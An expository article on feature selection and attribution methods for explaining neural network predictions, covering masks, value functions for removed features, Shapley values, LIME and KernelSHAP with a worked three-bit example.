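# Feature selection methods for explaining the predictions of neural networks

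## What does it mean to explain a prediction by selecting features?

A neural network turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into a prediction by running it through layers of arithmetic with thousands to billions of learned numbers. Even with all of these numbers, a person cannot easily work out why a particular application was refused. Researchers in explainable AI try to answer such questions, often by using feature selection methods to produce a short list of the parts of the input that account for the prediction.

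Statisticians have long selected features for whole datasets to learn which variables help predict an outcome. Selecting features for one prediction at a time is more recent. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which explains any classifier's prediction with a handful of weighted words or image regions. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) called the task "instancewise feature selection" in *Learning to Explain* and trained a neural network, L2X, to perform it. "Local" is the more common word for "instancewise", so local feature selection means choosing a subset of features separately for each input.

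### Features and masks

A feature is one unit of the input that a method can keep or remove. In a table, it is a column, such as age or income. In a text, it is usually a word and sometimes a sentence. A single pixel of an image means little to a viewer, so researchers often group pixels into patches. Chen and colleagues divided 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues used "super-pixels", which are connected regions of similar pixels. Features can differ from the numbers that the network uses in its computations. A text classifier may convert every word into a long vector, while the explanation records only whether the word is present.

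The choice of unit limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of regions can explain the label.

A mask is a string of zeros and ones, one digit per feature, that records which features to keep. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) apply a mask by keeping the value of feature j if digit j is 1 and replacing it with a special "missing" marker if digit j is 0. Choosing what should replace a missing feature is a harder problem, and the methods differ on it. An input with d features has 2^d possible masks. With 49 patches, there are already 211,876 ways to keep exactly four, so nobody tries every mask on a large image.

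### A three-bit example

Suppose a network's input is three independent fair bits, a, b and c. Bit c points to a if c = 1 and to b if c = 0, and the label equals the bit that c points to with probability 0.9. If the network has learned this rule perfectly, its output f, the probability that the label is 1, is 0.9 when the bit that c points to is 1, and 0.1 otherwise.

Now give the network the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. It outputs f = 0.9. Which bits explain that?

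The explanation could select a alone, since the label copies a here. But a matters only because c = 1, which suggests selecting a and c together. Changing b to 1 would leave the output at 0.9, so b seems irrelevant. However, someone who did not know c would have reason to expect a lower output after learning that b = 0.

Bit c is a switch feature, meaning that its value determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example, in which the task is to predict whether patients with chest pain will die. Cardiac imaging is the informative test when a patient has an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If the level is normal, the pain may not come from the heart, and a chest X-ray might be more informative.

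### Three distinctions

Local selection and selection for a whole dataset can select different features for the same network. In the three-bit example, every bit matters for some inputs, so a single selection for the whole dataset has to keep all three. A local selection needs only a and c when c = 1, and only b and c when c = 0. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature that matters across the dataset may not matter for one input, and vice versa.

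A subset also differs from a feature attribution, which gives every feature a score for one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution as a vector that distributes credit or blame for the prediction among the features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe selection as a coarse attribution in which every score is either one or zero. Keeping the few highest-scoring features turns an attribution into a subset, but it may not be the best subset of its size. For one ranking to yield the best subset at every size, the best set of n features must always lie inside the best set of n + 1, as Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) explain in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. Language can easily violate this condition. For example, the best single word to keep from a film review might be "decent", while the best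 pair might be "not bad", which leaves out "decent".

Scores carry more detail than a subset, but that detail is less reliable than it appears. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

In practice, the distinction between explaining a trained network and explaining the labels in the data causes the most trouble. One of the classifiers that Ribeiro and colleagues examined sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. The word is a correct and useful explanation of the classifier, but it doesn't show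 how atheists write. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes the network as a model of some phenomenon and the explanation as a model of the network, one step further from the phenomenon.

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that used LIME or SHAP, two popular methods of scoring features, and found that about 42.5% read the explanations as evidence about the data itself. They then ran both methods on simulated data with known relationships. A model had to be accurate for its explanations to match those relationships, but accuracy was not enough, because models with nearly identical accuracy can rely on different features. Correlation between features weakened the match most.

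Whether to explain the model or the data depends on what the explanation is for. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. One scoring method gave credit to body mass index, which the model never received, because it correlates with features the model used. For a refused loan applicant, such credit is an error, since changing a feature that the bank's model ignores will not change the decision. But it may be useful to a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, scores that spread credit over correlated genes recovered more of the 40 than scores that did not.

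The three-bit network has learned the true probabilities exactly, so an explanation of the network also explains the labels.

### The ideal subset

Write x for the input, S for a subset of features, and x_S for the values of the features in S. The ideal explanation is the smallest S for which

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x).

Someone who knows only the selected values would predict the label y with exactly the same probabilities as someone who knows the whole input. Jethani and colleagues credit this formulation to *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019), whose method can select a different number of features for each input. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) still starts from it. The probabilities may come from the trained network or from the population behind the data, depending on which we want to explain.

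For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the target is 0.9. Knowing only that a = 1 gives an average output of 0.7, because the output is 0.9 when c = 1, which happens half the time, and otherwise depends on the unknown b and averages 0.5. Knowing only b gives 0.3, and knowing only c gives 0.5, the same as knowing nothing. The only pair that gives 0.9 is a and c, so the ideal subset is {a, c}.

The definition does not always give a unique or informative explanation. For the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 1, there are two smallest subsets, {a, c} and {a, b}. The second works because a and b are equal, so the output is the same whichever one c selects. And if strong evidence for and against a class cancels out, so that the network outputs the same probability it would give with no information, the empty set satisfies the equation even though it leaves out all of that evidence.

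### Measuring how close a subset comes

On real data, p(y | x_S) rarely equals p(y | x) exactly, so a method needs a measure of the gap between them. The usual measures come from information theory, and a coin can illustrate how they work.

Entropy is the average surprise of an outcome, in bits:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is more predictable, and its entropy is 0.469 bits.

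Cross-entropy is the average surprise for someone who believes the probabilities are q when they are really p:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y).

A person who takes the 90% coin for a fair one has an average surprise of 1 bit per toss.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of that surprise that comes from the wrong belief:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)] = H(p, q) − H(p).

Mistaking the 90% coin for a fair one gives a KL divergence of 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The divergence is zero only when the belief is right. It is not symmetric, since mistaking a fair coin for the 90% coin gives 0.737 bits.

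Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. The result has an entropy of 1 bit for a person who does not know which coin was drawn, and 0.469 bits for a person who does. The mutual information between the coin and the result is the difference, 0.531 bits.

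The ideal subset is the smallest one with a KL divergence of zero between p(y | x) and p(y | x_S). For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, keeping nothing leaves a divergence of 0.531 bits, keeping a leaves 0.168, and keeping a and c leaves none. Keeping only b leaves 1.146 bits, which is worse than keeping nothing, because b = 0 on its own favours the wrong label. Ellinson and colleagues show that minimising cross-entropy leads to the same selections as minimising KL divergence. The two differ only by the entropy of p(y | x), which does not depend on S. Cross-entropy is more convenient in training because one can estimate it from labelled examples without knowing p(y | x).

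Mutual information averages over all inputs. The three bits together carry 0.531 bits of information about the label, and any fixed pair of them carries exactly half of that. Bit c alone carries none, so a method that tested features one by one would discard it, even though every ideal subset for an input where a and b differ includes it.

### Why small subsets, and what they cost

Without a limit on size the best answer would always be the whole input, which explains nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to understand it, even with every weight on display. US credit rules reflect a similar judgement. A lender must disclose its principal reasons for refusing an application, but according to a compliance firm's guide, Bankers Compliance's *Regulation B*, more than four reasons are unlikely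 to help the applicant. (The firm generally advises its clients to disclose them all anyway.)

Covert and colleagues found three ways in which existing methods trade size against accuracy. A user can set a minimum level of performance and look for the smallest subset that reaches it, fix the number of features and look for the best subset of that size, or add a penalty λ for every selected feature and minimise the sum of lost accuracy and penalties. In the three-bit example, with KL divergence as the loss, the third method selects the ideal subset {a, c} only when λ is below 0.168 bits. It selects a alone when λ is between 0.168 and 0.363 bits, and the empty set when λ is higher. The explanation of the same prediction therefore depends on the value of λ that the user picks.

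Experiments with L2X give an idea of how often a network's prediction changes on real data when only a few features are kept. Chen, Song and colleagues used L2X to pick ten words from each film review in a collection averaging 231 words per review, then ran the original network with all the other words blanked out. The network classified 90.8% of the reviews as positive or negative the same way it had with the full text. With one sentence kept per review, and a different network, the figure was just under 85%. For telling a handwritten 3 from an 8, keeping four of 49 image patches preserved 95.8% of the classifications. Each task has only two possible answers, so guessing would match about 50% of the time. Human readers shown only the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of reviews, compared with 83.3% when they read the whole text.

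### Three families of method

Covert and colleagues showed that 26 existing methods, for all their differences, rest on the same operation of removing features and recording what changes. Most of the methods that matter for choosing a subset belong to one of three families:

- Scores from cooperative game theory, above all Shapley values, treat features as members of a team and give each one its average contribution to the output, so that the highest scorers can serve as the subset.
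- Learned selectors are models that read an input and return a mask, after training on many inputs to keep the features that are most informative about the output.
- Searches for sufficient sets look for a subset that, held fixed, keeps the prediction unchanged whatever values the other features take.

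## How can a network be run with some features missing?

A neural network needs a value for every input to compute its output. The three-bit network, for example, cannot compute anything from a = 1 alone, because it also needs values for b and c. Every method that removes features therefore has to put something in their place.

The method of removing features determines the value function, v(S), which is the network's expected output when only the features in the subset S are known. Covert and colleagues require that v(S) equal the network's ordinary output when S includes every feature, and that changing the value of a removed feature not change v(S). Some popular methods fail the second condition. For tabular data, LIME replaces a removed category with a different one chosen at random. If the feature is binary, a removed 0 always becomes a 1, so the result still depends on the original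 value. Blurring parts of an image also fails because large shapes, such as mountains, remain visible.

### Fixed values

The simplest replacement is a constant. Write R for the removed features and r for a list of default values, known as the baseline. Then

v(S) = f(x_S, r_R).

RISE, which explains predictions about images by blanking random parts of them, replaces the missing pixels with zeros. For images, LIME replaces them with grey pixels. Using fixed values like these takes only one run of the network for each subset of features, so no other option needs less computation.

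A baseline of zeros is a problem because the network processes a zero like any other value. Suppose the input is a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. Keeping only a means running the network on a = 1, b = 0, c = 0. Setting c to 0 makes the network use b, and the output is 0.1, even though a = 1 is evidence for the label 1. Bit b is already 0, so removing it would change nothing, however heavily the network relied on it.

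Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that it can be useful to exclude a feature from an explanation by giving it the same value in the baseline as in the input. If the baseline for a refused loan applicant has the applicant's own age, the explanation leaves out age and covers only things that the applicant can change. They concede that in other cases no baseline is clearly better than the rest, and suggest averaging over many baselines.

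### Draws from the data

Averaging over baselines drawn from the dataset gives marginal removal:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

where X_R stands for the removed features of a randomly drawn row. To estimate it, a program takes K rows from the dataset, copies the removed features' values from each, runs the network K times and averages the outputs. KernelSHAP, a widely used implementation of SHAP, works this way. In the three-bit example, knowing only a again gives an average output of 0.7.

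Some methods draw the value of each removed feature from a separate row of the data, which can change the result. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of two bits that are always equal and a function that multiplies them. When both bits are removed, the average output is 0.5 if their values are drawn from the same row, but 0.25 if they are drawn from separate rows, because half of the pairs drawn separately never occur in the data.

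Taking all the replacement values from one row of the data keeps them consistent with one another, but they may still clash with the kept features. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows this with handwritten digits. Keeping some of a digit's pixels and taking the rest from other digits produces jumbles of strokes unlike anything in the training data.

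### Inputs unlike the training data

Training adjusts a network's outputs only on inputs like those in the training data. On other inputs the output can be almost anything, and a value function that averages such outputs can be misleading. Jethani and colleagues raise the same objection to replacing missing features with fixed values.

For example, suppose a fourth bit, d, always equals a in the data, and a network follows the three-bit rule on every real input but outputs 0 whenever a and d differ. Since they never differ in the data, this doesn't reduce the network's accuracy. If we keep only a = 1 and draw the other bits from the data, half of the draws have d = 1 and an average output of 0.7, and the other half have d = 0 and an output of 0. This gives v = 0.35, which is less than the 0.5 for knowing nothing. Knowing a = 1 therefore appears to count against the label 1, although on real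 inputs it always counts in favour or makes no difference.

Frye and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in a case where they knew the right explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In an outlier, the first five are readings of its opposite. They trained an outlier detector that made no mistakes, then scored the features by their Shapley values. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five features. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds failed at the highest. They failed because splicing two normal points together often produces an outlier. Drawing only values compatible with the kept features caused far fewer errors, though in this experiment the researchers knew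 the exact distribution to draw from.

### Draws that fit the kept features

Conditional removal averages only over inputs that agree with what is known:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S].

If the features are independent, this equals the marginal version. Otherwise, it requires the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones, which is different for each of the 2^d subsets.

The direct approach is to find the rows of the dataset that match the input on S and average the network's outputs over them. Frye and colleagues could do this for a survey with ten yes-or-no questions about drug use, but the approach fails with continuous measurements. If nobody else in the data has exactly the same blood pressure, the only matching row is the patient's own, and v(S) equals the full prediction whenever S contains blood pressure. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when every value is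 unique, all features receive the same score, whatever the network does. Including near-matches helps, but in their experiment the scores changed with how close a match had to be, and they found no clear way to choose this threshold.

Researchers can instead model the distribution. Some assume it is Gaussian. Frye and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder to fill in the missing features. This kind of network compresses inputs into a few numbers and generates new inputs from them. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained on many tables. These approaches need many runs of the network being explained for each subset, and any error in the modelled distribution carries over into v(S).

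### Surrogate models

A surrogate model avoids modelling the distribution. It is a second network, g, that learns to predict the first network's output from whatever features remain. At each training step, a program picks an input x and a random subset S, replaces the removed features with a marker, and adjusts g to reduce the squared error

E[(f(x) − g(x_S))²].

Many different inputs look identical after masking. If only a = 1 remains, f is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on b and c. The single guess with the smallest average squared error is the average output, 0.7. In general, the best possible g equals the conditional value function.

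The marker for a missing feature must be distinguishable from real data. Frye and colleagues used −1, which never occurred in their datasets. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) replaces missing features with zeros but also gives the surrogate model the mask as extra inputs, so that the model can tell a missing feature from a true zero.

On the drug survey, the surrogate of Frye and colleagues had a mean squared error of 0.0441, close to the minimum of 0.0436 that any method could reach from partial inputs. Their autoencoder scored 0.0536 and marginal removal 0.0634. On handwritten digits, the errors were 0.0121 for the surrogate, 0.0257 for the autoencoder and 0.0448 for marginal removal. The comparison favours the surrogate because it is trained to minimise this error, while marginal removal is not designed to estimate the conditional average.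 The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many runs as the autoencoder to estimate v(S) with the same precision. However, each new network needs its own surrogate, while one autoencoder can serve every network trained on the same data. A surrogate also has to generalise from a tiny fraction of the possible masks, since 49 image patches give more than 500 trillion of them.

A surrogate can also be trained on the true labels with cross-entropy loss, in which case it estimates p(y | x_S) in the data. Jethani and colleagues use this kind of surrogate in EVAL-X, a tool for scoring selections. An older method trains a separate model for every subset, which takes more computation because ten features require 1,024 models.

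### Three choices behind 26 methods

How to remove features is one of three choices that define an explanation method in the framework of Covert and colleagues. Another is which behaviour of the model to study. It could be the output for one input, the error on that input, or the average error over a dataset. The remaining choice is how to summarise the effect of removing many different subsets. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, write each summary as a formula. The simplest is v(all features) − v(all except feature i), the effect of removing one feature alone. Here is how some of the 26 methods fit:

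| Method | Removal | Behaviour studied | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (images) | Default values | Prediction | Weights of a simple additive model |
| RISE | Zeros | Prediction | Average output when the feature is kept |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal draws | Prediction | Shapley values |
| Permutation test | Marginal draws | Error over the dataset | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| Extremal Perturbations | Blurring | Prediction | Best subset of a fixed size |
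| L2X | Surrogate model | Difference from the full output | Best subset of a fixed size |
| INVASE | Features missing during training | Expected error for one input | Best subset, with a penalty on size |

The choices are independent, so any combination is a possible method, and Covert and colleagues tested more than 60 new ones. The framework also helps explain why two methods explain the same prediction differently. For example, both may compute Shapley values but give different scores because they remove features differently. However, the framework leaves out some important differences between methods. L2X and REAL-X, a later selector from Jethani and colleagues, are the same on all three choices but produce different explanations because their surrogates are trained differently.

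### Marginal or conditional?

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 over whether marginal or conditional removal is right. Marginal removal is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional removal is also called "observational" or "on-manifold".

The original network ignores the copied bit d. If the input is a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 1 and only d = 1 is known, marginal removal gives v = 0.5, the same as knowing nothing, because the network does not use d. Conditional removal gives v = 0.7, because d = 1 implies a = 1. The difference also affects selection. Keeping c and d gives 0.5 under marginal removal but 0.9 under conditional removal, as good as keeping a and c. Conditional removal therefore gives no basis for selecting a, which the network uses, over its copy d, which the network ignores.

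Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an almost identical example to argue for marginal removal. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers that someone feeds into the model. The real features a and d may have a common cause, but the only causal relation that matters inside the computer runs from the inputs to the output, and one can set one input without changing the others. They conclude that, to measure the effect of setting some inputs, one should draw the others from their joint distribution without conditioning on the inputs that were set. The paper that introduced SHAP defined v(S) conditionally and used marginal draws as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that v(S) should have been defined with the marginal draws, so approximating the conditional definition more closely makes SHAP worse.

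They also tested both versions on linear models and found that marginal scores came closer to the true contributions. But they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Chen and colleagues, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the same formula for the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the test compared both versions against the marginal value itself.

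Sundararajan and Najmi found the copied-bit problem in real data. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients, and the trained model used only three of the measurements. Conditional removal also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness audit, such scores could make people think a model uses a feature when it doesn't.

Frye and colleagues worry that an audit could make the opposite error. They trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the person's recorded sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its marginal score for sex averaged zero, while conditional scores were similar for both networks. Something similar happens in the example with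 the bits. A network that uses d in place of a gives the same output on every real input, but the marginal value of knowing only a = 1 drops from 0.7 to 0.5, while the conditional value stays at 0.7.

If the law forbids using sex in the calculation, the marginal score is the relevant one, provided that the spliced inputs have not distorted it. But a marginal score of zero does not rule out that decisions still vary with sex through other features.

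Chen and colleagues likewise tie the choice to the application. They trained a model on peer-to-peer loans and, for each applicant, replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting with the highest-scoring. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with marginal scores than with conditional ones. This is expected because the model's log-odds are linear, so marginal scores measure exactly the effect of this replacement. In their gene simulation, they found that a faster way to spread credit over correlated features was to train a model that does so itself and then use marginal scores. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

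Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal on different grounds, arguing that it is the only option consistent with the rules of probability. Someone who learns that d = 1 can infer that a = 1 and should already expect an output of 0.7, but a value of 0.5 doesn't reflect that inference. This argument holds if v(S) describes what an observer should expect, but Janzing and colleagues want v(S) to describe the effect of setting an input.

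One attempt at a compromise, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), multiplies the network's output by the probability density of the input, so that implausible splices contribute little.

Researchers disagree about which version is the norm. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work and the most common software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, from the same month, calls the conditional version standard. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the question is unsettled, although recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, use marginal draws by default. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper reporting Shapley scores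 state which value function it used.

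## How do Shapley values score features?

A value function assigns a number to every subset of features, so a single prediction from d features has 2^d numbers. Shapley values reduce these to one score per feature. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide money that partners earn together when what each partner adds depends on who else takes part.

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v, where v(S) is the amount that a coalition, or group of players, S can earn on its own. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the players. An empty coalition should earn nothing, so *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua et al., 2026) subtracts the network's average output from every v(S). The total to divide among the features is then the difference between this prediction and the average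 one.

### The formula

Suppose the features become known one at a time, in a random order. When feature i joins the features S that are already known, v changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the marginal contribution of i to S. The Shapley value of i is its average marginal contribution over all d! orders. Grouping the orders by which features come before i gives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

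where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S precede i, since there are |S|! ways to arrange those before it and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, write the same weight as 1/d divided by the number of subsets of that size. Every coalition size from 0 to d − 1 therefore counts equally, however many coalitions of that size there are. The number of subsets makes the exact calculation impractical for most networks, so programs usually estimate it.

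In the three-bit example, the input is a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. The value function is 0.5 with nothing known, 0.7 for {a}, 0.3 for {b}, 0.5 for {c}, 0.5 for {a, b}, 0.9 for {a, c}, 0.5 for {b, c} and 0.9 for all three. There are six orders:

| Order | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Contribution of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| a, c, b | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| b, a, c | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
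| b, c, a | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| c, a, b | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **−0.1** | **0.2** |

The scores add up to 0.4, which is the output of 0.9 minus the average output of 0.5.

Bit b gets a negative score even though the network ignores it when c = 1. In the half of the orders where b becomes known before c, learning that b = 0 lowers the expected output by 0.2. In the other half, c is already known, so learning b changes nothing. The score therefore describes how learning that b = 0 changes the output an observer expects when they may not yet know c, not the effect of changing b.

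Bit c has the opposite pattern. Alone it leaves the expected output at 0.5, but its score is 0.2 because it increases the effect of a and reduces the effect of b.

### Four axioms and one solution

Other ways of dividing the 0.4 are possible. Shapley's argument for this one is that no other rule satisfies a short list of requirements, or axioms. For a prediction, they have the following meanings:

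- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, with nothing left over.
- **Symmetry.** If two features make the same contribution to every subset of the others, they get the same score.
- **Null player.** A feature that never changes v gets a score of zero. Whether this covers every feature that the network ignores depends on how v removes features.
- **Additivity.** If a model's output is the sum of the outputs of two networks, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

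Shapley himself listed only three, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, because his version of efficiency also covered null players.

Sarpong and Commey outline why the axioms leave only one solution. In the simplest games, a group T earns a fixed amount if all its members are present, and nothing otherwise. The null player axiom gives zero to everyone outside T. Symmetry and efficiency then mean that the members must split the amount equally. Every game is a sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so additivity determines the scores for every game.

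The three-bit game, measured from its starting value of 0.5, breaks down into four simple games. Bit a alone adds 0.2, and b alone subtracts 0.2. The pair {a, c} adds another 0.2, because c = 1 means that a is the bit to use. The pair {b, c} also adds 0.2, because c = 1 makes b irrelevant and so cancels its effect. By symmetry, each pair's 0.2 is split equally, so a scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, b scores −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, and c scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Bit b's score is negative because half of the 0.2 that cancels its effect goes to c.

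Using Shapley values to explain one prediction doesn't require assuming additivity for unrelated games. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine a game's Shapley value even when applied only to the game itself, the smaller games in which only some of its players count, and sums and differences of these.

Many networks have several outputs, such as one probability per class. Programs usually score each output separately, and Biccari and colleagues proved that any rule that lets one output affect the scores for another must break at least one of the axioms. They also proved that similar networks get similar scores. If the outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.01 on inputs that occur in the data, no Shapley value differs by more than 0.02. This guarantee holds for conditional removal but not for marginal removal, which also runs the networks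 on inputs that never occur.

### LIME

LIME scores features in a different way, by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Draw random masks, by choosing how many features to keep and then which ones.
2. Run the network on each masked input and record the output.
3. Weight each masked input z by its closeness to the original x, using exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
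4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, with at most K features, by minimising the weighted squared error.

The linear model has the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d,

where zᵢ is the mask's digit for feature i. The coefficients are the scores. The limit K makes the explanation sparse, meaning that most scores are exactly zero, so LIME selects features and scores them in one procedure.

Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses K features with the lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty λ Σ|φᵢ| to the error. The penalty shrinks weak coefficients to exactly zero. LIME then refits the coefficients of the chosen features without the penalty. With 5,000 masks, explaining a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one by Inception, an image network, took about ten minutes.

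Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the network is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no sparse linear model that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled masks and showing it to the user. The random masks also introduce error, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the resulting uncertainty.

We can apply LIME to the three-bit example with all eight masks, the same v as before, and a weight that halves with each removed feature. The coefficients are 0.33 for a, −0.07 for b and 0.27 for c. With K = 2, LIME keeps a and c, the ideal subset. However, the three scores add up to 0.53 instead of 0.4, and with every feature present the linear model gives 0.86 instead of 0.9. A different rate of decay would give different scores, and the method doesn't determine which rate is right.

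### Shapley values as a regression

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction with a linear function of a mask. They call these additive feature attribution methods. They then asked which choice of coefficients has three properties:

- Local accuracy: with every feature present, g equals the network's output.
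- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's contribution to every subset rises or stays the same, its score does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee concluded that only Shapley values have all three properties, relying on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young. Young's theorem also requires symmetry, which they considered redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that symmetry is necessary. Its counterexample fixes one order of the features and gives each its marginal contribution in that order. In the three-bit example, the order a, b, c gives 0.2, −0.2 and 0.4, as in the first row of the table of orders. This rule has all three properties but violates symmetry, because it can give different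 scores to two features that contribute equally. Van Batenburg proves that, with symmetry restored and a correction for inputs with absent features, the Shapley values are the only solution.

If Shapley values are the right coefficients for an additive model, some version of LIME's regression might produce them. Lundberg and Lee found that it does when the weight of a mask that keeps the features in S is

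π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The method is called KernelSHAP, after this weight, the Shapley kernel. For the empty and the full mask the formula divides by zero, and the weight is infinite. An infinite weight allows no error, so φ₀ must equal v with nothing known, and the scores must add up to the rest of the prediction. A program can impose these two conditions directly and fit the other masks by ordinary weighted least squares.

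LIME gives the most weight to masks close to the full input and less weight as more features are removed. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a mask that keeps one feature has the same weight as a mask that removes one. Masks that keep about half the features have the least weight. With ten features, a mask that keeps one has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. Masks that keep or remove very few features are informative because they show a feature's effect when it is almost alone and when almost all the others are present.

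Lundberg and Lee give an intuition for why a regression can return Shapley values. A Shapley value is a difference between averages of v, and an average is the number that minimises squared error. Van Batenburg writes out the full proof, which uses the two conditions to eliminate φ₀ and one of the scores, then sets the derivative of the weighted error to zero. The kernel makes the resulting equations simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution is Shapley's formula.

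With three features, the kernel gives each of the six partial masks a weight of 1/3. The best fit is g = 0.5 + 0.3z_a − 0.1z_b + 0.2z_c, whose coefficients are the Shapley values. The table compares this fit with the LIME fit before the limit K removes b.

| Known features | v | LIME fit | Shapley fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.4 |
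| c | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.7 |
| a, b | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.7 |
| a, c | 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| b, c | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| a, b, c | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.9 |

The Shapley fit is exact when none or all of the features are known, but too high for every partial subset. LIME is closer on all of those subsets but does not match the prediction made with all the features. No additive model can match all eight values, because the effect of c depends on which other features are known.

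The choice of weights can matter a great deal. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), an earlier version of the work, compared LIME with the Shapley regression on a ten-feature decision tree. The two methods disagreed about whether some features had a positive or negative effect.

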